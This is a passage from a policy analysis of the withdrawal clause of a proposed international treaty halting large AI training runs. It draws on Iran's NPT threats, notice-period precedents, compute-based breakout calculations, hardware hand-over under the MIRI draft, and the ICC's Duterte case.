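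The campaign resumed in September, when lawmakers submitted an NPT withdrawal bill to parliament's Presiding Board (Press TV, *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board*, 2026). Later that month the deputy speaker said parliament would consider it (Israel National News, *Iranian official*, 2026). Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, then suggested that Iran could leave if hostilities resumed (Sputnik, *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume*, 2026). On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader, called on the authorities to discuss withdrawal.

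None of this led to a notice of withdrawal. On 23 November the foreign ministry's spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said that nobody had told the ministry about a decision to leave and that Iran was still a party, according to TASS's *Iran has yet to communicate its decision regarding NPT membership to MFA*. The same day, the chairman of parliament's national security committee said that exit bills were already registered and that parliament could pass one urgently once the state had decided. His remarks, in TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*, make clear that parliament would follow the leadership's decision rather than make it. Fakti.bg's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* also found no sign of a formal notice.

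A threat of this kind has advantages over a notice because it doesn't start the three-month waiting period or give the Security Council a withdrawal to consider. Iran also keeps the benefits of membership. In Mehr News Agency's *Iran not to drop its conditions under pressure, threats*, Baghaei named the right to peaceful nuclear energy as one reason for belonging. The registered bills make the threat more believable because they would shorten the process of leaving. Rezaei's condition also told Iran's opponents which action might lead Iran to withdraw.

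Because the threats come from parliament and other bodies, the government can encourage them or let them fade without reversing a formal decision. In October a reporter asked Baghaei whether the ministry would use the bill as leverage against IAEA pressure. Sputnik Iran's *بقائی* (2026) quotes his reply that the debate was very serious and that Iran was a member for now.

It is hard to tell whether the threat has worked. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) suggested that a new full-scale attack had become less likely by mid-November, but linked this to the US midterm elections. Threats also lose force when repeated, and almost eight months had passed since Shariati introduced his bill.

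Iran's case also shows a drawback of stricter grounds. Attacks by two nuclear-armed states on inspected nuclear sites come closer to the plain meaning of Article X than anything the United States cited when it left the ABM Treaty. Yet Germany's 2004 proposal would have kept Iran from leaving, because the IAEA's board had found it in breach of its safeguards agreement. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has signed, keeps a party bound until the end of any armed conflict it is fighting. This prevents hasty exits in wartime, but it also keeps a state in the treaty while others are attacking it.

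During a halt, a government could have allies in its legislature introduce a withdrawal bill a few weeks before a vote on the training limit. No treaty can stop a parliament from debating, and rules that apply only after formal notice would not directly affect this tactic. Those rules could still weaken it by making the consequences of leaving clear in advance.

### Grounds that a halt treaty could name

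Finke assessed possible conditions for relaxing a halt and rated "extraordinary events" low on both accuracy and verifiability. Drafters could instead name specific events, such as a state outside the treaty approaching the training limit, a proven violation by a party, or a failure to hold a scheduled review.

Finke considers progress by a state outside the treaty a typical reason for withdrawal, though he admits that such situations are hard to predict. In his scenario, such a state, previously well behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The treaty's inspectors would have no right to enter the country, so the evidence would come from satellite images, chip-makers' sales records and national intelligence agencies.

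The higher the limit, the more visible the preparations would be. Finke assumes a limit near the scale of a single American data centre's contribution to a current frontier run, and a site of that size is difficult to hide. The MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is far lower. If sixteen H100 chips need about two years to reach it, 128 of them need about three months and would cost roughly $4 million at 2025 prices. Even if real training runs needed several times as many chips, many countries could approach the limit in an ordinary building. A party could then claim at almost any time that the ground for withdrawal existed.

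A higher trigger would help. On the same arithmetic, a run of 10^26 FLOP in three months would take about 12,800 H100s costing $400 million, and chip-makers and intelligence agencies are more likely to notice a purchase of that size. The treaty could allow withdrawal only when an outside state approaches that figure. But by the time anyone could leave, an outside state could already have trained systems forbidden to the parties.

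A party could also create this ground itself by letting its companies sell chips to the outside state, so the clause should exclude any party whose exports contributed to the build-up. Naming the event also shows that the parties foresaw it, which makes it harder for a state to rely on the Vienna Convention's rule on unforeseen changes of circumstances.

A proven violation is easier to define, because the treaty's own inspectors can visit the suspected site and examine its records. But states may disagree about whether a violation has been proven. Finke describes how the United States and Russia have accused each other of violating the Biological Weapons Convention, and neither accepts the other's account. Any party could invent a reason to leave if an allegation were enough. But if the treaty required a finding by a body on which the accused state had a veto, no finding against a great power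 would pass.

The inspectors could make the finding within a fixed time, without the Executive Council's approval. A clause should also prevent a violator from citing its own breach, or another state's response to it, as grounds for leaving. Even with these rules, a government that learned of a secret training run from a source it could not reveal would have to choose between exposing the source and leaving without a recognized ground.

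If the ground for withdrawal were a missed review, anyone could easily check whether it had been met. This ground would reassure governments that fear a halt might continue only because nobody asks whether it is still needed. The treaty would have to set the review date in advance. The NPT set a date only for its first review conference, five years after entry into force, and left later ones to be called at the request of a majority.

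A state that wants to leave could prevent the review by refusing to attend or by blocking the agenda, so the ground should be unavailable to a party that helped cause the failure. It should also apply only when a review does not meet, not when it meets and fails to agree. Diplomats from 130 states attended the 2026 NPT conference, which was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. Russia objected to the text in 2022, and the United States blocked agreement in 2015. If failure to agree had been a ground for leaving the NPT, either country could have created that ground by objecting.

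It can also be hard to say who caused a failure. Do Hung Viet, the president of the 2026 conference, never put the final draft forward for adoption and said that no single state had blocked it.

A closed list of grounds would leave out some real emergencies, and a state facing one might secretly stop complying. An open list ending in "other extraordinary events" would let an outvoted state avoid the tests for the named grounds. A workable compromise is to keep this general ground but attach heavier duties to it, so that a state has a reason to use a named ground if one applies.

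### Who should review the grounds

The treaty could leave the judgement to the departing state, give it to a political council, or refer it to a court or similar panel.

| Reviewer | Main advantage | Main weakness in a halt led by the United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Departing state | It can act quickly and keep its intelligence secret | An outvoted state can always describe some event as extraordinary |
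| Political council | It can negotiate and offer remedies during the notice period | Each of the two powers could block a decision against itself |
| Court or panel | Neither power controls the result | It may rule too late, and a great power may ignore it |

Review by the Security Council would hardly restrain either leading party, since both have a permanent seat and a veto. The problem is worse in the MIRI draft's Executive Council, which works by consensus and begins with only two members. A departing state that kept its vote could block any finding against itself. If the rules removed that vote, its rival would decide alone, and neither government is likely to sign a treaty on those terms. A council could do better if it included several other states and could decide without the departing one, but the two powers would have to give up their joint control.

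Court review may be too slow. President Carter announced on 15 December 1978 that the United States would end its defence treaty with Taiwan, and the US Supreme Court dismissed the challenge on 13 December 1979, shortly before the termination took effect. A halt with the four months' notice Finke proposes would need a much faster procedure. Judges would also have to weigh secret intelligence, and they are poorly placed to tell a government what its supreme interests are.

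Drafters could separate the factual question from the political one. A standing technical panel would decide only whether the named event had occurred, for example whether an outside state had assembled 12,800 advanced chips, and would report before the notice period ended. The departing state would still decide whether the event endangered its supreme interests. The panel's finding would not stop a state from leaving, and some governments would still leave on a pretext, but the treaty could set lighter duties for a departing state whose ground the panel had confirmed.

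### Who may take the decision under national law

Under international law, the validity of a withdrawal notice depends mainly on who signs it. Helfer explains that a head of state, head of government or foreign minister can validly withdraw a country from a treaty even if its constitution required parliament's approval. The other parties to a halt therefore cannot count on a country's own laws to void a notice that breaks them.

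They may still gain from the delay such a rule causes. In 2017 the UK Supreme Court held that ministers could not begin the country's exit from the European Union without legislation. As the University of Michigan Law School's *Treaty Exit* explains, the court relied heavily on a 1972 statute that had made EU law a source of British law. Leaving would therefore have changed the constitution, which ministers could not do alone. Parliament soon approved the withdrawal, so the ruling only postponed the notice.

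The US Constitution has no provision on leaving treaties. In 1798 Congress passed a law ending four treaties with France, and during the nineteenth century it often authorized or directed presidents to end others. Presidents began regularly ending treaties on their own in the 1920s and 1930s. Supporters of this practice argue that because a president can refuse to ratify a treaty the Senate has approved, a president can also undo the ratification. Opponents reply that leaving a treaty should require the consent of both the Senate and the president, because joining one does.

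The Supreme Court dismissed *Goldwater v. Carter*, the challenge to Carter's termination of the Taiwan treaty, without a majority ruling on whether a president acting alone may withdraw from a treaty. Four justices thought the case raised a political question unsuitable for courts. Justice Powell rejected that view but agreed to dismiss the case because Congress had taken no official action against the termination, and Justice Marshall supported the dismissal without giving reasons. Of the three dissenters, only Justice Brennan addressed the merits, and he sided with Carter on the narrow ground that presidents may decide which foreign governments to recognize. When members of the House of Representatives sued over the ABM withdrawal, a district court dismissed their case, partly because they lacked standing.

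Powell's opinion suggests that Congress could help protect a halt by passing a law, when the United States joins, that requires congressional consent to any withdrawal. A president who ignored the law would create the open conflict with Congress that Powell found missing in 1979. A court might still call the matter political, but the president would have to defy a statute rather than act where the law was silent, which would make leaving politically harder.

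How easily a president can withdraw also depends on the agreement's legal form. The Michigan analysis finds it generally accepted that presidents can withdraw on their own from an agreement that rests only on presidential authority, as the Paris Agreement did in American law. Political commitments, such as the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, are just as easy to leave. A president might be tempted to use one of these forms for a halt to avoid a difficult vote in Congress, but the next president could then end American participation with a single decision.

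### A halt written into national law

A treaty binds states, but companies train most of the largest AI systems. A government joining a halt would therefore usually need a national law that bars its companies from exceeding the training limit and sets penalties. That law can remain in force after the government leaves the treaty, because in most countries the executive cannot repeal legislation, even where it can withdraw from a treaty without the legislature's approval. If a president withdrew the United States from a halt and Congress did not repeal the law, an American company that trained a model above the limit would still be breaking American law.

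Leaving a treaty and repealing the related domestic law can be separate steps. This became an issue when President Trump threatened to leave the North American Free Trade Agreement, because Congress had passed a separate act to implement it. Iran's exit bill likewise has a separate provision to repeal the 2015 law on the nuclear deal.

The protection depends on legislators keeping the law and prosecutors enforcing it. A president could decline to enforce the law, or run a secret government project outside its terms. A majority in Congress could repeal it, perhaps during the notice period. In China, where the leadership controls the legislature, the need to repeal the law would add little delay. The law would therefore restrain the United States more than China, and American negotiators might ask for something in return, such as earlier access for inspectors in China.

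The wording of the national law can also remove the protection. Some implementing laws contain what Helfer calls a "self-destruct" clause, which ends the law automatically when the executive terminates the treaty. The American law implementing the free trade agreement with South Korea has one. A legislature that wants its ban on large training runs to survive a withdrawal should leave that clause out and write the training limit into the law itself, rather than refer to the treaty's limit.

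## Setting the notice period

The remaining parties can use the notice period to persuade the departing state to stay, to inspect its data centres while they still have the right to enter, and to prepare a response. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, found withdrawal provisions in 70 per cent of the agreements she sampled. She argues that details such as the notice period keep states from using those provisions opportunistically.

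Talks during the notice period sometimes persuade a state to stay. Under Article 68 of the Vienna Convention, a state may revoke its notice at any time before it takes effect. North Korea reversed its first withdrawal from the NPT just before its three months ran out. South Africa gave notice to the International Criminal Court on 19 October 2016 and revoked it on 7 March 2017, about four and a half months later, so a four-month period would have expired before it changed course. Helfer records that the Gambia also revoked its notice to the court, while Burundi left.

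A withdrawal clause needs a separate rule for inspections during the notice period. The MIRI draft allows up to twenty challenge inspections a year in each party's territory. These are visits to suspected sites, which the host government must open within 24 hours. But the Executive Council must approve each one by consensus, so if the United States or China gave notice, it could veto every challenge inspection of its own territory until the day it left. Inspectors could still visit declared sites, but a government planning to train AI before its withdrawal took effect would probably do so elsewhere. Drafters could prevent this by providing that a notice of withdrawal automatically authorizes challenge inspections until the withdrawal takes effect.

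### Notice periods in existing treaties

The periods in major treaties range from three months to two years.

| Treaty | Notice | Must the state cite extraordinary events? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Three months | Yes |
| New START (2010) | Three months | Yes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | 90 days | Yes |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Six months | Yes |
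| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Twelve months | Yes |
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | One year | No |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | One year | No |
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Two years | No |

Treaties that allow withdrawal only in an emergency mostly require six months' notice or less, while those that require no reason make a state wait a year or more. This makes sense because a state whose survival is at stake cannot wait long, and a state that needs no reason to leave would otherwise face no obstacle. The exception is the nuclear ban treaty, which combines emergency grounds with twelve months' notice, and the MIRI draft follows it.

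Koremenos and Nau analysed the notice periods of 86 agreements. Finke calculates that a four-month period falls at the 28th percentile of these, so roughly seven in ten require at least four months. The NPT, New START and the Chemical Weapons Convention are among the quicker treaties to leave, even though Koremenos and Nau found that treaties addressing enforcement problems tend to have longer notice periods.

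The NPT's notice period may be only three months because nuclear weapons take a long time to build. A state with no nuclear programme needs years to produce a bomb after leaving the treaty, so the other parties have much more than three months' warning. A state leaving a halt with its data centres intact might need only weeks or months to build a prohibited system, so the notice period would have to provide more of the warning.

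A long notice period does not seem to put states off joining. Peacock and colleagues examined 619 environmental treaties, mainly using membership data from 2004 to 2014. States were more likely to sign treaties with relatively long notice periods, although few treaties had them. States were also more likely to sign if they had already accepted similar withdrawal clauses in other treaties, which is a reason to choose a conventional period such as twelve months.

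Peacock and her co-authors think a 24-month notice period burdens a signatory little more than a 12-month one. That is plausible for treaties on fisheries or pollution. Under an AI halt, a state that had to wait an extra year to withdraw could lose its lead over a country outside the treaty, so governments would probably bargain hard over the length of the notice period.

Drafters can also delay exit with a waiting period before any state may give notice, as in the Paris Agreement. When President Trump announced on 1 June 2017 that the United States would leave, the waiting period and the one-year notice period put the earliest possible exit at 4 November 2020, more than three years away. His government did not change its mind during the delay, and the United States left on that date. It rejoined soon afterwards and later gave notice again.

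### How much time the other parties need

A notice period is long enough if it passes this test:

notice period + breakout time > time to detect + time to decide + time to act

The left side is the time between the announcement of withdrawal and the completion of a dangerous system. The right side is the time the remaining parties need to learn what is happening, agree on a response and carry it out.

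If a state leaves openly and keeps its obligations until the notice period ends, the others learn of its plans from its letter, and detection takes no time. If it secretly starts training on the day it sends the letter, the notice period drops out of the left side. The others then have only the breakout time, and must use part of it to discover the breach. Peacock and her co-authors note that states do not always fulfil their obligations until they formally withdraw, so drafters should check a proposed period against both cases.

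### The calculation when the chips stay in place

Suppose the departing state has a cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, which is roughly the speed of an H100. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they reach 40 per cent of that speed. The cluster then performs

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second,

or about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day.

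At that rate, the cluster would pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours, and the lower limit for post-training, 10^23 FLOP, in about 42 minutes. Scher and colleagues estimate that training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which this cluster could do in a day and a half. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, five hundred times the 10^24 limit, would take about 145 days.

The draft's procedure for resolving disputes is quick by diplomatic standards. A government accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Scher and colleagues admit that even five days may be too long. The cluster could perform about 5 × 10^24 FLOP before the acknowledgement was due. After five days for clarification and one more for inspectors to gain entry, it could have performed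 2 × 10^25. So no realistic procedure can stop a state with this hardware from exceeding the limit once it starts, and other states can only hope to act before it finishes a much larger run.

Suppose the remaining parties need 60 days to agree on a response and 180 days to carry it out, for a total of 240. These numbers are invented but not pessimistic, given that the Security Council took no action in 2003 when North Korea left the NPT. If the departing state needs 145 days for its run, the notice period must exceed 240 − 145 = 95 days. Four months would be just enough, with about 27 days to spare.

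That margin disappears easily. The earlier estimate that sixteen H100s would take a week to perform 10^22 FLOP implies that each chip does about 10^15 useful FLOP per second, two and a half times the speed assumed here. At that speed, the run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP takes 58 days. Better methods would also shorten the run. If the computation needed for a given level of ability kept falling by a factor of three each year, a state leaving two years into the halt could match the ability produced by the original 145-day run in about 16 days. The halt's restrictions on research should slow that progress, but drafters cannot count on them to stop it.

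| What the departing state needs to do | Breakout time | Notice needed if the others take 240 days |
|---|---|---|
| A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP at the assumed speed | 145 days | More than 95 days |
| The same run with faster arithmetic | 58 days | More than 182 days |
| An equivalent run after two years of better methods | 16 days | More than 224 days |
| A run just above 10^24 FLOP | 7 hours | About 240 days |

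A state might also be able to produce a dangerous system with far less than 5 × 10^26 FLOP by further training a powerful model from before the treaty. The same cluster would provide 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in ten days. It is safest to assume that breakout time will shrink towards zero as the halt goes on, and to choose a notice period that covers the whole response by itself. On these numbers, that means at least eight months.

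If the departing state keeps its hardware in place, a notice period only delays it. When the period ends, the state is at least as close to building the forbidden system as when it gave notice, and probably closer, because its engineers have had time to prepare the data and code. The value of the period depends on what the other parties do with it. If they spend it arguing, as governments often have, they gain only the delay.

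### The calculation when the state must build first

A departing state without a large data centre would need more time. Finke, using figures from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. The fastest planned schedule for a one-gigawatt data centre is twelve months. A gigawatt would power several times the 100,000 chips in this example, so the smaller site would probably take less time, but twelve months is a useful upper estimate.

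The construction time helps the other parties only if the treaty keeps it from overlapping with the notice period. The MIRI draft defines a covered cluster by the chips in it, so a hall with power and cooling but no chips is not covered. A state could finish such a hall during the notice period, install its chips on the day it left the treaty and begin training almost at once. The table shows the approximate time from the notice to the end of a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, assuming the state can obtain the chips.

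| State of the data centre | Four months' notice | Twelve months' notice |
|---|---|---|
| Already built | 9 months | 17 months |
| Four-month build during the notice period | 9 months | 17 months |
| Twelve-month build, starting with the notice | 17 months | 17 months |
| Four-month build, starting after departure | 13 months | 21 months |
| Twelve-month build, starting after departure | 21 months | 29 months |

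If a data centre takes four months to build, a state that may build during the notice period loses no time compared with one that already has a data centre. Forbidding construction until the state has left the treaty adds four months, whatever the length of notice. A drafter who cannot persuade governments to accept a longer notice period could ask for this ban instead. Large building sites are visible to satellites, so the ban would be fairly easy to check.

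Finke warns that these building times could fall as companies gain experience, or if a smaller site became enough for a training run at the limit. Smaller sites are already enough under a limit as low as the MIRI draft's, so construction would add almost nothing to the breakout time of a state that wanted only to exceed 10^24 FLOP.

### Four months or twelve

Finke recommends four months' notice, Miotti's treaty sets six, and the MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, requires twelve. Finke's period differs so much from the MIRI draft's because Finke and Scher's team had different dangers in mind.

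Finke wants the signatories to have time to stay ahead of an outsider that has begun to build a data centre. Since the fastest builder might finish in four months, he sets the notice period at four months. If a signatory noticed the construction after 30 days and gave notice immediately, it could begin training 30 days after the outsider. With a cluster like the one above, the outsider would have performed about 10^26 FLOP by then, a lead that a great power could probably make up.

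With twelve months' notice, a signatory that reacted on the first day would still have to wait until eight months after the outsider started training. The outsider could perform about 8.4 × 10^26 FLOP in that time, more than the whole run in the example. A government facing that prospect would have a strong reason to break the treaty.

A short notice period also has a drawback if the outsider builds slowly. If construction took twelve months, a signatory that gave four months' notice on day 30 would be free to train about seven months before the outsider could start. It would have ended its restraint because of a site that might never operate. Finke also says his scenario assumes the signatories cannot reliably prevent or predict an outsider's acquisition of chips. Good monitoring of chip sales would give earlier warning and weaken the case for such a short period.

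Scher and colleagues are mainly concerned about the departing state. They chose twelve months to give inspectors ample time to certify that the state will be unable to build dangerous systems after it leaves, which includes removing or disabling its chips. The separate web version of the clause, *Article XV*, has the same period and purpose. The MIRI draft relies on the coalition to stop outsiders from building such systems, by sanctions or ultimately by force, so no party should need to leave to compete.

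These purposes conflict. Finke's signatory needs its chips to catch up with the outsider, but under the MIRI draft it would lose them before it left. A compromise of eight months wouldn't work well either, because it would be too long if the outsider builds in four months and might be too short to clear a large country's data centres.

The treaty could instead vary the notice period by the reason for leaving. The ordinary period would be twelve months. A party that cited an outsider's progress could leave after four months if the technical panel described earlier confirmed the facts within, say, 60 days. Otherwise, the ordinary period would apply, counted from the original notice. A state could no longer shorten its wait merely by calling its reasons an emergency, and a state facing real competition from an outsider would not have to choose between falling behind and cheating.

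Neither figure deserves much weight. One of the MIRI draft's authors has publicly expressed little confidence in its specific withdrawal terms, disclaimed expertise in the subject and predicted that negotiators would spend a lot of time on the terms. The same author doubts that leaving would be attractive, because the coalition would keep chips from countries outside it and might disrupt their AI projects. That would make the length of notice less important, but only if the coalition survived the member's departure, which is doubtful if the member is China or the United States. Finke derived his figure more explicitly, but from a single scenario and from building times that may soon be out of date.

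### Notice given before a vote

A long notice period delays an outvoted state's exit only if the state waits for the result before giving notice. The MIRI draft schedules a review conference three years after the treaty takes effect and every three years after that. A government that expected to lose an argument over the training limit at one of these conferences could give notice a year beforehand. If the conference went its way, it could revoke the notice, and if not, it could leave the next day. Until the conference ended, the other governments would be negotiating under an explicit threat of withdrawal.

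An extraordinary-events clause would not stop a determined government from doing this. A better safeguard would be to bar any withdrawal from taking effect within six months after a scheduled review or vote on lifting the halt. A state that gave notice early would still have to wait six months after losing the vote. The rule would also delay a state with a genuine emergency by up to six months, so it should not apply to a party whose ground for withdrawal the technical panel had confirmed.

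### When notice starts a race

Notice gives the other parties time to prepare, and their preparations can make the departing state more determined to leave. Scher and colleagues fear that if one country withdraws to race towards superintelligence, others might follow. Their response could begin long before the withdrawal takes effect. A rival that hears of the notice has good reason to plan data centres, recruit engineers and collect training data, none of which necessarily breaks a limit on training. The departing state sees this activity and concludes that staying is too risky, even if it gave notice only to win concessions. Other governments may then give notice themselves as a precaution, since they can revoke it later.

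The Washington Naval Treaty had the longest notice period in the table above, but this did not keep the treaty in force. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended in 1936, at the close of its minimum term. Finke observes that several parties had by then violated it, some in spirit and some outright. Because one party's notice ended the treaty for all of them, every navy knew two years ahead when the limits would lapse. The limits applied to the ships' features, such as displacement and gun diameter, so a navy could design larger ships before the treaty expired without exceeding them.

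Ending the treaty for everyone spared the other signatories from having to stay within the limits while Japan exceeded them. But it also let one government's decision release all the fleets at once, just as either country's withdrawal would end a halt between only the United States and China. A battleship takes years to build after the limits lapse, and rivals can watch it being built, whereas the cluster in the example needs only 145 days for its run and would look from outside much like a cluster running older models.

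The last weeks of notice would be especially dangerous. If both powers had their clusters ready, each day's head start would allow an extra 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP of computation. A government that secretly began 30 days early would have performed about 10^26 FLOP by the time its withdrawal took effect, and the others would have little time left to prove the breach or punish it. Each side would suspect the other of doing this. Inspectors should therefore be most active at the end of the period, and they should also visit the remaining parties' data centres so the departing state can see that nobody else has started.

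A treaty could also forbid every party to build or expand AI data centres during the notice period. This would remove much of the visible activity that feeds a race, but it would leave the remaining parties unprepared if the departing state did leave. A twelve-month notice period has room for both a pause and preparation. For the first four months, nobody would be allowed to build, and governments would try to settle the dispute. If the departing state had not cancelled its notice by then, the remaining parties could use the other eight months to prepare. That is enough time for the fastest builders to finish a data centre, but not for a project on a twelve-month schedule. The departing state would stay under the ban until it left. A four-month notice period would leave no time to prepare after such a pause.

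## Requiring a departing state to hand over hardware and keep some duties

Even a long notice period does little good if the departing state still has its chips when it ends. Article XV of the MIRI draft therefore requires a state to give up its AI hardware before it leaves. The article states this duty in one paragraph, and most of the practical detail comes from Article V, which governs chips while a state is a party.

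### The steps in the MIRI draft

After giving notice, a state must cooperate for twelve months with the Coalition Technical Body and the members of the Executive Council. They must certify that after leaving, the state will be unable to "develop, train, post-train, or deploy dangerous AI systems". Inspectors would start with the government's register of chip clusters, which lists the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers.

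The state must then dispose of every covered cluster. It can move the chips abroad to a place under Council-approved control, or make them permanently inoperable. The draft applies the same choice to other assets that could help build superintelligence, such as advanced chip-making equipment. Factories also use such equipment to make processors for phones and laptops, so a departing state could lose an industry that has little to do with AI. Drafters could let the state keep the machines for those products, but inspectors would then have to stay and check what the factories made.

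If the state destroys its chips, inspectors must oversee the work, and a destruction certificate records the result. Broken or retired chips count as working until that certificate exists, and nobody may salvage the components without permission. If the state ships its chips abroad, inspectors may watch each transfer. Scher and colleagues leave the methods of destruction to an annex that negotiators would still have to write.

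The last step is certification, but Article XV does not specify who signs the certificate or what happens if the inspectors refuse to issue one. It obliges the state to cooperate, so a government could argue that it is free after twelve months whatever the inspectors conclude. A drafter can rule out that argument by making the certificate a condition of leaving, since, as Helfer notes, a withdrawal that skips a required step is ineffective. The inspectors would also need a deadline, perhaps 60 days after the state declares that it has finished, so that they could not keep the state in the treaty indefinitely.

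The certificate's standard is also too strict to apply literally. It requires that a state be unable to deploy any system above the treaty's thresholds. DeepSeek has openly released its R1 model, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the draft's limit, so any state with a copy and enough chips to run it would fail. A more workable certificate would confirm that inspectors had accounted for every registered cluster and that the remaining chips could not complete a training run of a stated size within a stated time.

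If the departing state is the United States or China, it could veto every proposed destination for its own chips, because the Council works by consensus. In the version of the article on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, the treaty's inspection agency approves the destination instead. This is safer, provided the departing state cannot veto the agency's decisions.

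### How much a partial hand-over achieves

Inspectors may miss some chips, or a government may give up most of its hardware and stall over the rest. Even a partial hand-over delays the state's AI development. The 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier calculations performs 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, and a smaller cluster takes proportionally longer to do the same computation.

| Chips left | Time to pass 10^24 FLOP | Time for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
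|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 145 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 4 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 40 years |

Removing nine-tenths of the chips would delay a very large training run by years, though the state could still exceed the draft's limit. Inspectors should therefore start with the largest sites, which are also the easiest to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate data centres with about 10,000 H100s or more, but are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100.

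The amount of hardware to remove depends partly on decisions made years earlier. Article VI of the draft lets the Council cap annual production of AI chips, expressly to prevent stockpiles that would help a state build superintelligence soon after withdrawing. The cap would take effect before any state gives notice, while governments are still cooperating.

Someone also has to pay for the hardware. If sixteen H100s cost $500,000, a cluster of 100,000 costs about $3.1 billion, and in many countries a private company would own it. Scher and colleagues note that the US government can take private property for public purposes if it compensates the owner. Article XV does not mention compensation, and a government that had to ask its legislature for the money might miss the deadline. The treaty could instead let owners sell their chips to buyers in the remaining parties, since Article VI already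 presumes approval for such transfers.

Destroying the chips early would make it harder for a government to change its mind about leaving, because revoking its notice would not bring them back. Inspectors could instead switch off and seal the clusters during the four-month construction pause suggested earlier, and wait until the following eight months to ship or destroy them. But this would leave the chips within the state's reach for longer.

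### What a state cannot hand back

A state that had given up all its chips would still have its trained models, its training methods and the people who understand them. A model is a set of files, and no inspector can confirm that a government has deleted the last copy. If the state later obtained new chips, it could train an existing model further, which takes far less computation than starting again.

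Methods are just as hard to surrender. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, about as much as two years of ordinary progress. The draft's ban on research should limit what a state learns during the halt, but it no longer binds a state that has left. If the computation required fell by a factor of three each year, then after three years the 1,000 chips in the table could produce an equivalent system in about 18 months instead of 40 years.

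Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier work. Under the draft, inspectors may interview people who used to do restricted research and track where they work, but Article XV does not extend those powers after a state withdraws.

Offering these researchers work elsewhere would have a lasting effect. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, kept former Soviet nuclear scientists employed on peaceful projects, and a 1992 American law offered up to 750 visas to weapons scientists and other specialists from the former Soviet Union. The remaining parties could make similar offers during the notice period. The departing state would probably see this as poaching and might stop its researchers from leaving.

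A departing state keeps its knowledge even after it hands over its hardware, so a certificate issued on the day it leaves becomes less reassuring each year. The state could buy or make new chips, and inspectors would no longer have a right to look for them. The treaty therefore needs some duties that continue after withdrawal, above all a duty to admit inspectors.

### Surviving obligations in other treaties

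Scher and colleagues propose that a departing state hand over hardware, but they could not readily find a similar duty in past withdrawal clauses. The nearest precedents are treaties that still bind a former party in some way and proposals about nuclear material.

In Resolution 1887, the UN Security Council (2009) encouraged countries that export nuclear material and equipment to reserve a right to demand them back if the buyer ended its safeguards agreement with the IAEA or the agency's board found it in breach. The right would also cover any plutonium or enriched uranium that the buyer had produced with the imports. The Council separately urged exporters to require that inspections of those goods continue after a safeguards agreement ended.

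These paragraphs use only the words "encourage" and "urge", so a buyer is bound only if its supplier wrote the condition into the sale. The resolution also provides no way to collect material from a government that refuses to return it. Even a direct demand can fail. In *Full Text of UN Resolution 1874*, adopted earlier in 2009, the UN Security Council demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal from the NPT and return to the treaty and its inspections, but seventeen years later North Korea has done neither.

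The Vienna Group of Ten's *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024), a working paper by eleven governments, listed discouraging withdrawal among the subjects for the 2026 review conference. The conference ended without an agreed document, so the return of material still depends on individual suppliers.

The supplier's approach may suit AI chips better than uranium. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, so a few companies could put a return clause into most sales. The clause would bind buyers in many smaller countries, but it would do little to restrain the United States, where Nvidia is based, or China to the extent that it makes its own chips.

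**The International Criminal Court.** Article 127 of the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, lets a state leave one year after giving notice. The state is still bound by obligations that arose while it was a party, including unpaid dues. It must also keep cooperating with criminal proceedings that began before it left, and the court may continue with any matter already "under consideration".

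The case against Rodrigo Duterte, a former president of the Philippines, has tested that last phrase. The International Criminal Court's *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Rodrigo Roa Duterte* (2026) gives the dates. In February 2018 the prosecutor announced a preliminary examination of killings in Duterte's campaign against drugs. Five weeks later the Philippines gave notice of withdrawal, which took effect on 17 March 2019. Judges did not authorize a full investigation until September 2021, which Duterte's lawyers argued was too late.

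On 22 April 2026 a majority of the appeal judges rejected that argument. They held that the preliminary examination was already a matter under consideration when the Philippines left, so the court could still try crimes from the years of its membership. Ochoa (2026), in *A Not So Clean Break*, stresses the judges' view that a state should not escape its responsibilities by leaving in response to an examination. Duterte's lawyer, Nicholas Kaufman, complained to reporters that the ruling does not settle when an examination becomes a matter before the court. He said, as GMA News reported, that an investigation might now open even twenty years after a state leaves.

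The day after the appeal ruling, another panel of judges confirmed the charges, and the court scheduled the trial to open on 30 November 2026, according to Radio Generation's *ICC set to begin historic trial of former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte* (2026).

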